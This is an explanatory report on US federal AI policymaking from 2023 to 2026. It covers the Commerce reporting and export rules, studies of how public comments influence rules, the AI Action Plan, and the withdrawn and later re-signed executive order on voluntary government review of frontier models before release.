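Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect information from the developers of powerful models. On 11 September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and studies the defense industry, published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the *Federal Register*. The proposal is probably the closest the federal government has come to regulating the training of frontier models through ordinary rulemaking.

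A developer would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between its machines. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

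The Bureau would then have sent companies questions about the security of the training process, who owned the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, a company would have had to keep confirming that it had nothing to report. The Bureau thought that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, passed the thresholds, and it estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It would have kept the answers confidential, so the public would not have seen them.

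The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about whether American industry can support national defense. Much of the proposal argues that this includes information about AI models, because manufacturers already use them in military aircraft and signals intelligence and the government needs to know whether they are reliable and secure. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have decided independently whether the act covered the proposed rule. The Bureau had a fairly good case, since the act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It would have been much harder to justify requiring approval before a model's release under the same words.

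The Bureau had already used the power. In January 2024, without first proposing a rule, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. Those companies were answering its questions in confidence more than seven months before the public could comment on whether the Bureau should ask such questions regularly.

The public had 30 days to comment, the minimum under the Defense Production Act. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked that the proposed requirements include broader reporting on red-team tests, a confidential way for employees to report concerns, and a registry of chips. Developers could mark sensitive parts of their comments confidential and could already communicate privately with the Bureau through the survey, so the public file would not contain everything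 the Bureau knew about their views.

The proposal never got much further. In November 2024 AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished. Two months later Trump revoked the order behind it, and there is no sign that Commerce has taken the proposal up since. If the Bureau had finished the rule in time, Trump's officials would have had to follow a formal process to repeal it and be able to justify the repeal in court. Because it was only a proposal, they could leave it alone. The Defense Production Act remains, so a later administration could try again.

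### The 2025 rule on chips and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, did become law, because the Bureau used its export powers and skipped the proposal stage. The Bureau issued it as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, with legal effect from 13 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and comments were due the same day. The Bureau said it delayed compliance to give people time to study the rule and respond.

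According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025), the rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and for the first time extended licensing to the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Because of exemptions, buyers in a small group of close allies could get chips fairly freely, and most other countries could get limited quantities. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

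The National Foreign Trade Council, a trade association, said its members supported the rule's security aims but complained that Commerce appeared to have developed it outside the standard procedures. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Anthropic, which also lobbied on the rule, had published its position in April 2025. It wanted to keep the controls and tighten them in some ways, for example by lowering the number of chips that buyers in the middle group of countries could get without a license. It also wanted countries with secure data centers to be able to buy more. The developer and its main type of supplier therefore wanted different outcomes, which is easy to miss in accounts that treat "the AI industry" as one lobby.

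The official record of the rule lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). They had little chance to affect the outcome because on 13 May 2025, two days before the comment period closed, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would issue a replacement. The Bureau said in its press release that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Officials told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. Commerce had not repealed the rule through any procedure, so it did not have to answer the comments.

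The rule then remained in place, unenforced, for a year and a half. In May 2026, at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) examined the press release's legal effect. Commerce argued that it had only announced the beginning of a rulemaking. GAO found that Commerce had taken none of the steps toward repeal and that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect. But GAO also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because the decision was final, applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do. Commerce should therefore have sent it to Congress.

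The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to pursue export violations, so an exporter that relied on the press release took some risk that a later administration would disagree with it.

In an ordinary rulemaking, *State Farm* would have required Commerce to explain the repeal in detail and consider keeping part of the rule. The export exemption removed that requirement, so Commerce needed only a press release of a few paragraphs. Opposition from Nvidia and others probably influenced the decision, since the stated reasons closely match industry's complaints. But foreign governments also objected, and the new administration was already hostile to Biden's AI policies, so the timing alone cannot show who persuaded whom.

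### What Commerce has done in 2026

Commerce has dealt with AI chips three more times this year and has not once published a proposal and waited for comments.

On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials had presumed that they would deny such licenses, but they now consider each application individually if the exporter meets several conditions. For instance, shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips first. The rule was final and took effect the day it was published. Because the Bureau classed it as significant, it still fell under Clinton's order, so OIRA's log of meetings is one of the few public records of any lobbying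 on it.

On 26 February Commerce sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", which it had earlier described as a more streamlined replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. OIRA's meeting log should list any meetings its staff held with companies in those 15 days, but it would not include a company's request to the Commerce Secretary or someone at the White House to stop the rule.

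The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed most of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, but kept a few provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The new rule requires licenses for chips that overseas data centers use to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. It also adds license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. It took effect on 19 November, the day it was published.

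Although Commerce issued the rule, its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is part of the White House. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that departments had disagreed about issuing the rule.

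WilmerHale also questions whether the Bureau has the power it used. The Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. This history would help a challenger considerably in an ordinary case under *Loper Bright*, but that decision interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions, which do not apply to export controls. A data center operator would have to show that the Bureau had clearly gone beyond the export statute, which is harder.

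Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider raising concerns either through "agency engagement" or in written comments, which are accepted until 19 January 2027. The comments go to the Bureau, which says it did not write the rule. A company that wants to change the rule would do well to talk to the Treasury and the National Security Council too, and nothing requires those conversations to appear in the docket.

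## Who files public comments on AI and whether they change policy

The federal government often asks for public comments on AI without proposing a rule. An agency or White House office publishes a request for information, which is a set of questions with a deadline. Anyone can answer, and officials are free to use or ignore the answers.

An agency that proposes a rule must respond to the significant comments it receives. Courts used to consider whether it had done so as one part of deciding whether the rule was reasonable. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, the Supreme Court first called responding a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). An agency that issues a request for information has no such duty, and there is usually nothing to sue over. In its *Notice of Request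 for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules were holding AI back and said it would not reply to individual submissions.

A company can still gain by answering. Officials often ask before they have settled on a policy, when it is easier to change their minds, and they may later turn a suggestion into a rule or an order. But a company that knows those officials can make the same case in a meeting. A meeting is also better for sensitive information, since the government often publishes the answers and asks people to leave out confidential material.

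### Who comments, and with what evidence

Tran and colleagues studied what commenters on AI policy cite. They searched the Federal Register for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that were clearly about AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance document. Some dockets were for proposed rules and others were for requests for information. The researchers dropped 10,452 of the 13,698 comments because they were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed form letters and unreadable files. Businesses filed 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

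The researchers converted each comment to plain text and had a language model extract every sentence that cited a source and identify the source. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand, and the model found more than 80 percent of the citations in them. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. When they compared types of commenter, they accounted for comment length and for some organizations commenting on many dockets.

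Businesses cited fewer sources than any group except individuals. A comment from a university or civil society group contained more than twice as many citations as a company's comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and government commenters cited government documents more than three times as often. Civil society groups cited more of every type of source. Businesses relied mostly on websites, but that category includes company blog posts and technical reports, so the low count of research articles may understate how much technical material they supplied. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. Companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations, in which case their own comments don't show the industry's full case.

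A little over half of 779 commenters cited their own research at least once, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Tran and colleagues had expected companies to do this more than others, because an earlier study of the food industry had found that pattern. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, produced 55 percent of all the self-citations. About 16 percent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues write at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their table doesn't support this. Businesses' self-citations did go more often to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, but preprints made up 42 percent of all the research cited, so this doesn't count much against businesses.

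These results count against the idea that companies bury regulators in technical material, at least in public. They don't show that companies have little influence, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to measure. A company can win an argument without citing evidence if nobody else knows, for example, what a safety test would cost, and a university can cite forty papers without changing a policy. Evidence probably helps somewhat. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, though an official who values a comment may lack the power or the wish to act on it.

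### The AI Action Plan

The best-known request for information on AI came in February 2025, when the White House was preparing the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in his first week back in office. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) gave people until 15 March to suggest policies in no more than 15 pages. The notice committed officials only to taking comments "into consideration".

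Published totals differ. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments a few days after the deadline. When officials released the comments in April, the White House (2025) reported over 10,000, and the think tank IFP counted 10,068. These comments probably make up most of the 13,698 that Tran and colleagues collected, since they downloaded comments from the same government site.

According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 of the comments came from individuals. About 95 percent of those concerned copyright, and most were very short and hostile. IFP also used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organizations. Frontier developers wrote more than other organizations about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

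In its submission, OpenAI (2025) mainly asked for a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the Commerce Department information about their models and, in return, get relief from state AI laws. It counted 781 state AI bills already that year. It conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law. Anthropic (2025) put more weight on security, and asked for stronger federal testing of models and tighter export controls. Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws too, a theme that Just Security found across many of the submissions. It also asked for copyright exceptions that would let developers train on protected works.

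The White House published the 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. Below is a comparison of the plan with twelve of the three companies' requests.

| Company | Request in March 2025 | In the July 2025 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws for companies in a voluntary federal program | Partly: agencies may limit some funding to states with burdensome AI laws |
| OpenAI | Keep the country tiers in Biden's chip export rule, with more countries in the top tier | No: Commerce had abandoned the rule in May |
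| OpenAI | Protect training on copyrighted material | No: nothing on copyright |
| OpenAI | Faster government adoption of AI | Yes |
| Anthropic | More federal capacity to test models for security risks | Yes |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Partly: mainly better enforcement and closing of loopholes |
| Anthropic | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Partly: faster permits but no target |
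| Anthropic | Better federal data on AI's economic effects | Yes |
| Google | A federal law to override state AI laws | Partly: the same funding limits |
| Google | Copyright exceptions for training | No: nothing on copyright |
| Google | Faster permits and a stronger power grid | Yes |
| Google | Training for workers | Yes |

Most of these requests therefore appear in the plan in some form. Anthropic wrote in July that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. It also objected to the administration's decision, made days before the plan came out, to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China.

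Matches between the submissions and the plan don't show that the submissions influenced it, because the administration had announced its aims before anyone commented. Trump's January order promised American dominance in AI, and the request for comments said the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The companies knew this and wrote accordingly. OpenAI, for example, opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's order. A company's request that follows the president's stated policy will probably match his eventual plan even if nobody in the White House reads it.

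Many commenters also asked for the same things. IFP counted 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure alone, so the plan's section on power and permits does not show whether a comment from Google, Anthropic or a trade association made a difference. The plan does not credit ideas to commenters, and the request required every submission to include a statement letting the government reuse it "without attribution". The companies could talk to White House officials between March and July, so even an idea that clearly came from one company could have reached officials outside the comment process.

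Cases where policy differed from what companies requested are a little more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the government to keep a modified version of Biden's chip rule, but the Commerce Department dropped the rule two months after OpenAI's submission. So frontier developers did not get everything they wanted on chips.

Raising an issue in many comments did not get it into the plan either. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but the plan did not mention it. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation, which was much closer to the position of OpenAI and Google. IAPP also compared the plan with 755 comments from organizations and found that it left out two other common requests, a federal privacy law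 and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The White House made fighting "woke AI" a top priority, though only a few organizations had asked for that. It seems more likely that the administration chose comments it already agreed with than that comments changed its mind.

The AI Action Plan had no legal force of its own. The day it was released, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it, on data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. The orders bound agencies, but the public had no proposed text to comment on.

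### What happens to comments on rules

Ordinary rulemaking is easier to study because researchers can compare the text an agency proposed with the text it adopted.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006), an influential early study, compared the requests in almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the rules' content while other commenters did not, and that businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage. The sample is small and old, and the rules drew about 55 comments each on average, so most of them attracted less attention than a major AI regulation would.

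More recent work casts doubt on how much comments change policy. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarize, examines 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and checks whether the binding text changed when an agency cited a comment. In about two-thirds of the citations, it did not. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will survive in court while keeping the policy they wanted. A company cited in the explanation of a final rule therefore can't assume that it won anything. Still, about a third of the citations did come with a change, which is a fair amount if the changes were important.

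*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines whether individual obligations in draft rules, such as deadlines and reporting duties, changed after public comment. The researchers used a language model to match 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings with the obligations they addressed. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against about 52 percent of the rest. Within individual rulemakings, the gap was smaller and statistically inconclusive, so the researchers could not separate the effect of attention from differences between rulemakings. Most of the revised obligations had received no comments. Agencies apparently change their drafts a great deal for their own reasons, so a study that counts every change as a response to comments will exaggerate the comments' influence.

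*DOCKET* (2026), a study of AI tools for handling comments, examined 1,000 cases in which a comment addressed a particular provision. A language model sorted them by how the agency responded. In 13.8 percent, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that the proposal had lacked. A person who checked a sample confirmed four-fifths of these labels, so the true share may be nearer 11 percent, unless the model also missed some. In another 15.8 percent, the agency dealt with the commenter's concern in its own words. It rejected the suggestion in about 35 percent.

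Small requests in public comments succeed more often than large ones. For rules with a big economic impact, *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study, found that agencies made some change on 42 percent of issues. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. Objections to a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. This pattern would favor a company that wants a definition narrowed or a deadline explained over one that wants no rule at all. *Policy Influence*, an analysis of which lobbying coalitions got what they sought, found little evidence that public pressure campaigns raise a coalition's chances.

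Some of the lobbying on a rule happens after the comment period, when the draft goes to the White House budget office for review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups lobbied the office on only 126 of them. For those rules, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency submitted with the version it later published, and found that 18 percent of the text changed on average. The agency had already taken account of public comments before submitting the draft, so these changes arose during the review.

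Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change in the text. Each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 points. In one case, a drug company group asked for a delay in a rule affecting a common asthma medicine, and the final rule allowed an extra year. Unions could succeed too. After the union for Social Security judges lobbied the office, a mandatory program that the judges had opposed became a three-year pilot.

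Haeder and Yackee estimated that meetings attended only by public interest groups had a larger effect than industry meetings, at about five points, but there were too few public interest meetings for the result to be statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't clearly show, as readers often assume, that industry lobbying works and public interest lobbying doesn't. Industry's more certain advantage is in attendance. In an earlier study by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, 65 percent of the people at these meetings represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups.

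Haeder and Yackee caution that the association they found between lobbying and changes to rules may not be causal. Groups may lobby on rules that the White House already wants to change. The researchers partly accounted for this by counting how often the White House had reviewed each rule before, but that is a rough measure of what officials privately thought. Their main measure shows how much a rule's text changed, but not whom the change helped. The results held when they weighted changes by importance.

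The method also misses an opponent's biggest possible win, stopping a rule entirely. It compares the draft with the final text, and a rule dropped during review has no final text. The AI chip rule that Commerce sent to the budget office in February 2026 and withdrew 15 days later would not have appeared in the results.

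## Executive orders and the AI order withdrawn in May 2026

Agencies must publish a proposed rule and answer comments on it, but a president can sign an executive order that nobody outside the government has seen. A company that wants different wording therefore has to reach the president or the people writing the order. In May 2026, Trump withdrew an order on advanced AI models after the White House had sent out invitations to the signing. He signed a slightly different version twelve days later. The first version leaked, so outsiders can compare the two.

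### From draft to signature

The formal procedure for executive orders comes from one that President John F. Kennedy signed in 1962. An agency that wants an order sends a draft to the president's budget office with an explanation of its purpose and legal basis. The budget director passes it to the attorney general, whose Office of Legal Counsel checks its form and legality, and the Office of the Federal Register then looks for clerical errors. If the budget director or the attorney general objects, the president can still sign, but the draft must come with a statement of the reasons.

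White House staff write most of the important executive orders. The staff secretary, who manages the papers that reach the president's desk, circulates drafts to senior advisers and the relevant departments.

The lawyers who check an order work for the administration and rarely publish their reviews. They often add a limit to a legally doubtful provision, which is why so many orders have a clause applying them only as far as the law permits. Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" has such a clause. It also covers only "non-statutory documents" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

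The White House may consult companies about a draft order but does not have to. OIRA's public log covers meetings about agency rules, so a meeting about a draft order does not appear there. The Federal Register prints an order only after the president signs it.

### What an order can require of a company

The leading case on the limits of executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months after the order the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and Truman's order had support from neither.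 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labor disputes in 1947 and had decided against it.

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the same case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action and weakest when the president defied Congress. When Congress had said nothing, the president acted in a "zone of twilight," where the outcome would depend on circumstances.

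No statute gives the executive branch a general power to license AI models, so an order requiring developers to get federal approval before releasing a model would rest on uncertain legal authority at best. Biden's 2023 order could require reports on large training runs only because of the Defense Production Act. A president who wanted more would have to stretch an older law, such as the export statutes, or ask companies to cooperate.

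Presidents have more freedom over what the government itself does. They can tell agencies which products to buy, or tell government lawyers whom to sue, as Trump did in his December 2025 order on state AI laws. But statutes limit this freedom too. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order in which President Clinton had barred agencies from signing large contracts with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. The court held that the order conflicted with federal labor law.

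### Why the president need not give reasons

*State Farm* requires an agency to explain a change of policy. That requirement doesn't apply to presidents, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The act does not mention the president, and the justices would not apply it to the office unless Congress said so expressly. The case arose from the 1990 census, in which the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas, most of them in the military, as residents of their home states. This cost Massachusetts a House seat, and the state argued that the method was arbitrary under the act. Massachusetts could not use the act against the Commerce Secretary's figures either, because they had no legal effect until the president sent them to Congress.

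A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, as the steel companies did, or sometimes that it conflicts with a statute. But courts will not review whether the president looked at the evidence or considered an alternative. Nobody can sue over a president's reasons for dropping an order, even if a phone call prompted the decision.

Agencies that carry out an order are subject to the act. But a company can generally challenge only a final decision that has legal consequences, and a voluntary program may never produce one. Like most executive orders, the June 2026 order also includes a provision that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

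Presidents can revoke executive orders as easily as they sign them. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other presidential actions. This did not automatically cancel the guidance and agreements that agencies had already produced under the order, so three days later Trump told officials to review that work and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. A company that gets a favorable order also risks losing it after the next election.

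### The plan for an order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and initially gave access to about 50 organizations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was soon almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the government's response, partly because banks were likely targets of attacks.

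The earliest plans were stricter than anything Trump later signed. When White House staff first briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late April, officials were considering a working group of executives and government officials to design oversight of new models, possibly including a formal government review. Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to models without the power to block them. According to the Miami Herald's *Donald Trump's AI Executive Order*, Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing a model, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed the White House was studying an order that could block unsafe models.

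Hassett compared the idea to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Wiles, the chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." Commerce and the intelligence agencies were also competing for control of model testing, which Commerce led through CAISI.

By Tuesday 19 May, the plan was voluntary. The Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI, along with cloud providers, chip companies, security firms and banks, according to The Information. Developers would share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release. Industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to three people cited in Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). Some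 in industry had also asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, and the version officials described on Tuesday gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models qualified.

Some of the outside pressure was for stricter terms. That week Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives published a letter urging the president to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

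### Who persuaded the president

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office the following afternoon. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

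Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in late March, plays a part in all the detailed accounts. Staff briefed him on the draft that week and believed he would support it. He began to object on Wednesday night and phoned Trump on Thursday morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", a senior White House official told Politico. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Politico's sources were that official and two other people, all anonymous. The official seems to have wanted the order signed, and so had some reason to blame Sacks, but two other sources confirm that Sacks took industry's objections to Trump.

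Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are much less clear. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had convinced Trump not to sign. Musk called this false, saying that he had spoken to Trump only after Trump decided and still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), from the news agency AFP, reports both denials.

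Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that all three conversations took place between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. This timing doesn't strictly contradict the denials, since Trump apparently made up his mind in that same period and could have spoken to Musk and Zuckerberg just afterward. The article also says that some tech executives objected before the cancellation, but doesn't name them.

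Semafor's sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. If that is right, the two chief executives could have made their case through other people, so the timing of the phone calls matters less than the denials suggest. Neither denial, as Pigman reports it, rules this out.

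Other explanations involve little or no lobbying. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend the event at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send more junior people. These explanations can all be partly true. Trump probably didn't need much persuading if he already disliked regulation and the best-known guests weren't coming.

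Some secondhand accounts identify Axios' anonymous source more specifically than Axios did. The source also called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributes the remark to a government official, and Lennett's (2026) *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* appears to attribute it to Sacks.

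The AI industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported its outline, and the company's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that OpenAI wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Kahn reports that Anthropic also favored the voluntary system. The cancellation was therefore a defeat for both companies, whose models had prompted the order and who had attended the official briefing. Supporting the order was also in their interest, since they were already sharing models with the government and might have preferred to do so under settled terms.

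Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, thought the order was about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be. They conceded that 90 days was a serious drawback in a fast-moving market, that CAISI might lack the staff to review every model, and that officials could use the choice of early users to favor some companies. But they argued that withdrawing the order would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still get access to models through private arrangements that varied from case to case. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic's models three weeks later partly support this argument, although by then Trump had signed a version of the order and it had not prevented them.

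### Twelve days later

Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, began reviving the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models were only getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, senior aides met at the White House, with Sacks joining by phone, and Trump approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that people in the tech industry thought negotiations were still going on that morning.

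Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. It became Executive Order 14409, and the Federal Register published it on 5 June.

Anthropic called the order an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI. OpenAI welcomed it and published its blueprint the same day. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the blueprint asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggests that this request reflected business interests as well as concern about safety, because large, rich companies could handle required reviews more easily.

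### What changed in the text

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole May draft. The draft has two substantive differences from the White House text of the signed order. The other differences are small corrections, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government".

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access to a covered model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
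| Commerce's part in designing the system | Agencies consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce | Agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Same |
| Who chooses the early users | Developers together with the government | Same |
| Licensing | Disclaimer of any licensing power | Same words |
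| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury leads | Same |
| Criminal use of AI | Prosecutors give priority to existing hacking and fraud laws | Same |

In both versions of the order, the government's 30 days with a model come before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", the companies and infrastructure operators that receive early access. Many news reports say instead that the 30 days come before public release. A model could therefore spend 30 days with the government and then more time with trusted partners before its public release, and the order doesn't limit that second period. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could presumably offer less and still take part.

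The cut in the window from 90 days to 30 is the best evidence that companies influenced the text. Industry officials had asked for a shorter window, though some wanted 14 days. According to WIRED's sources, Trump signed once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days, which implies that the companies' consent mattered to him. But the public doesn't know which companies asked for 14 days, and some officials may have had their own reasons for thinking 90 too long. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, treats 30 days as a compromise between factions inside the administration. Both explanations could be right, since companies and officials who agree often help each other.

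There is no sign that any company sought the change involving Commerce. It named the Secretary where the text had named only a subordinate, in a system that Commerce had wanted to lead. This looks like a department protecting its territory, which suggests that not every late change to an order comes from lobbying.

Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory, but the signed order's only protection against this was already in the draft. The relevant section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Treasury also kept the lead on software flaws, which are normally a job for the government's cybersecurity agency or NIST, although a tech industry source had questioned that choice. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, concluded that Sacks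 had "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war".

One of Axios' sources gave Sacks more credit, attributing to him the 30 days, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the licensing language. The leaked draft already contained all of this except the 30 days. Sacks may have won the other points earlier in May, when officials were still discussing a power to block releases, or the source may have given him too much credit.

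If Sacks did win them earlier, the most important change came before that week. At some point before 19 May, the administration went from considering a "green light" for new models to a purely voluntary system. This mattered far more than the cut from 90 days to 30, but the public knows much less about how it happened. The cause could be lobbying, Wiles's opposition to licensing, or advice from government lawyers that the president had no power to require approval. No draft from early May has come out that would help show which.

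In an ordinary rulemaking, at least some of the requests for 14 days would probably have appeared in the docket, and the agency would have had to justify 30 days with evidence, even if Trump had pressed for that number.

### What the government has done under the order

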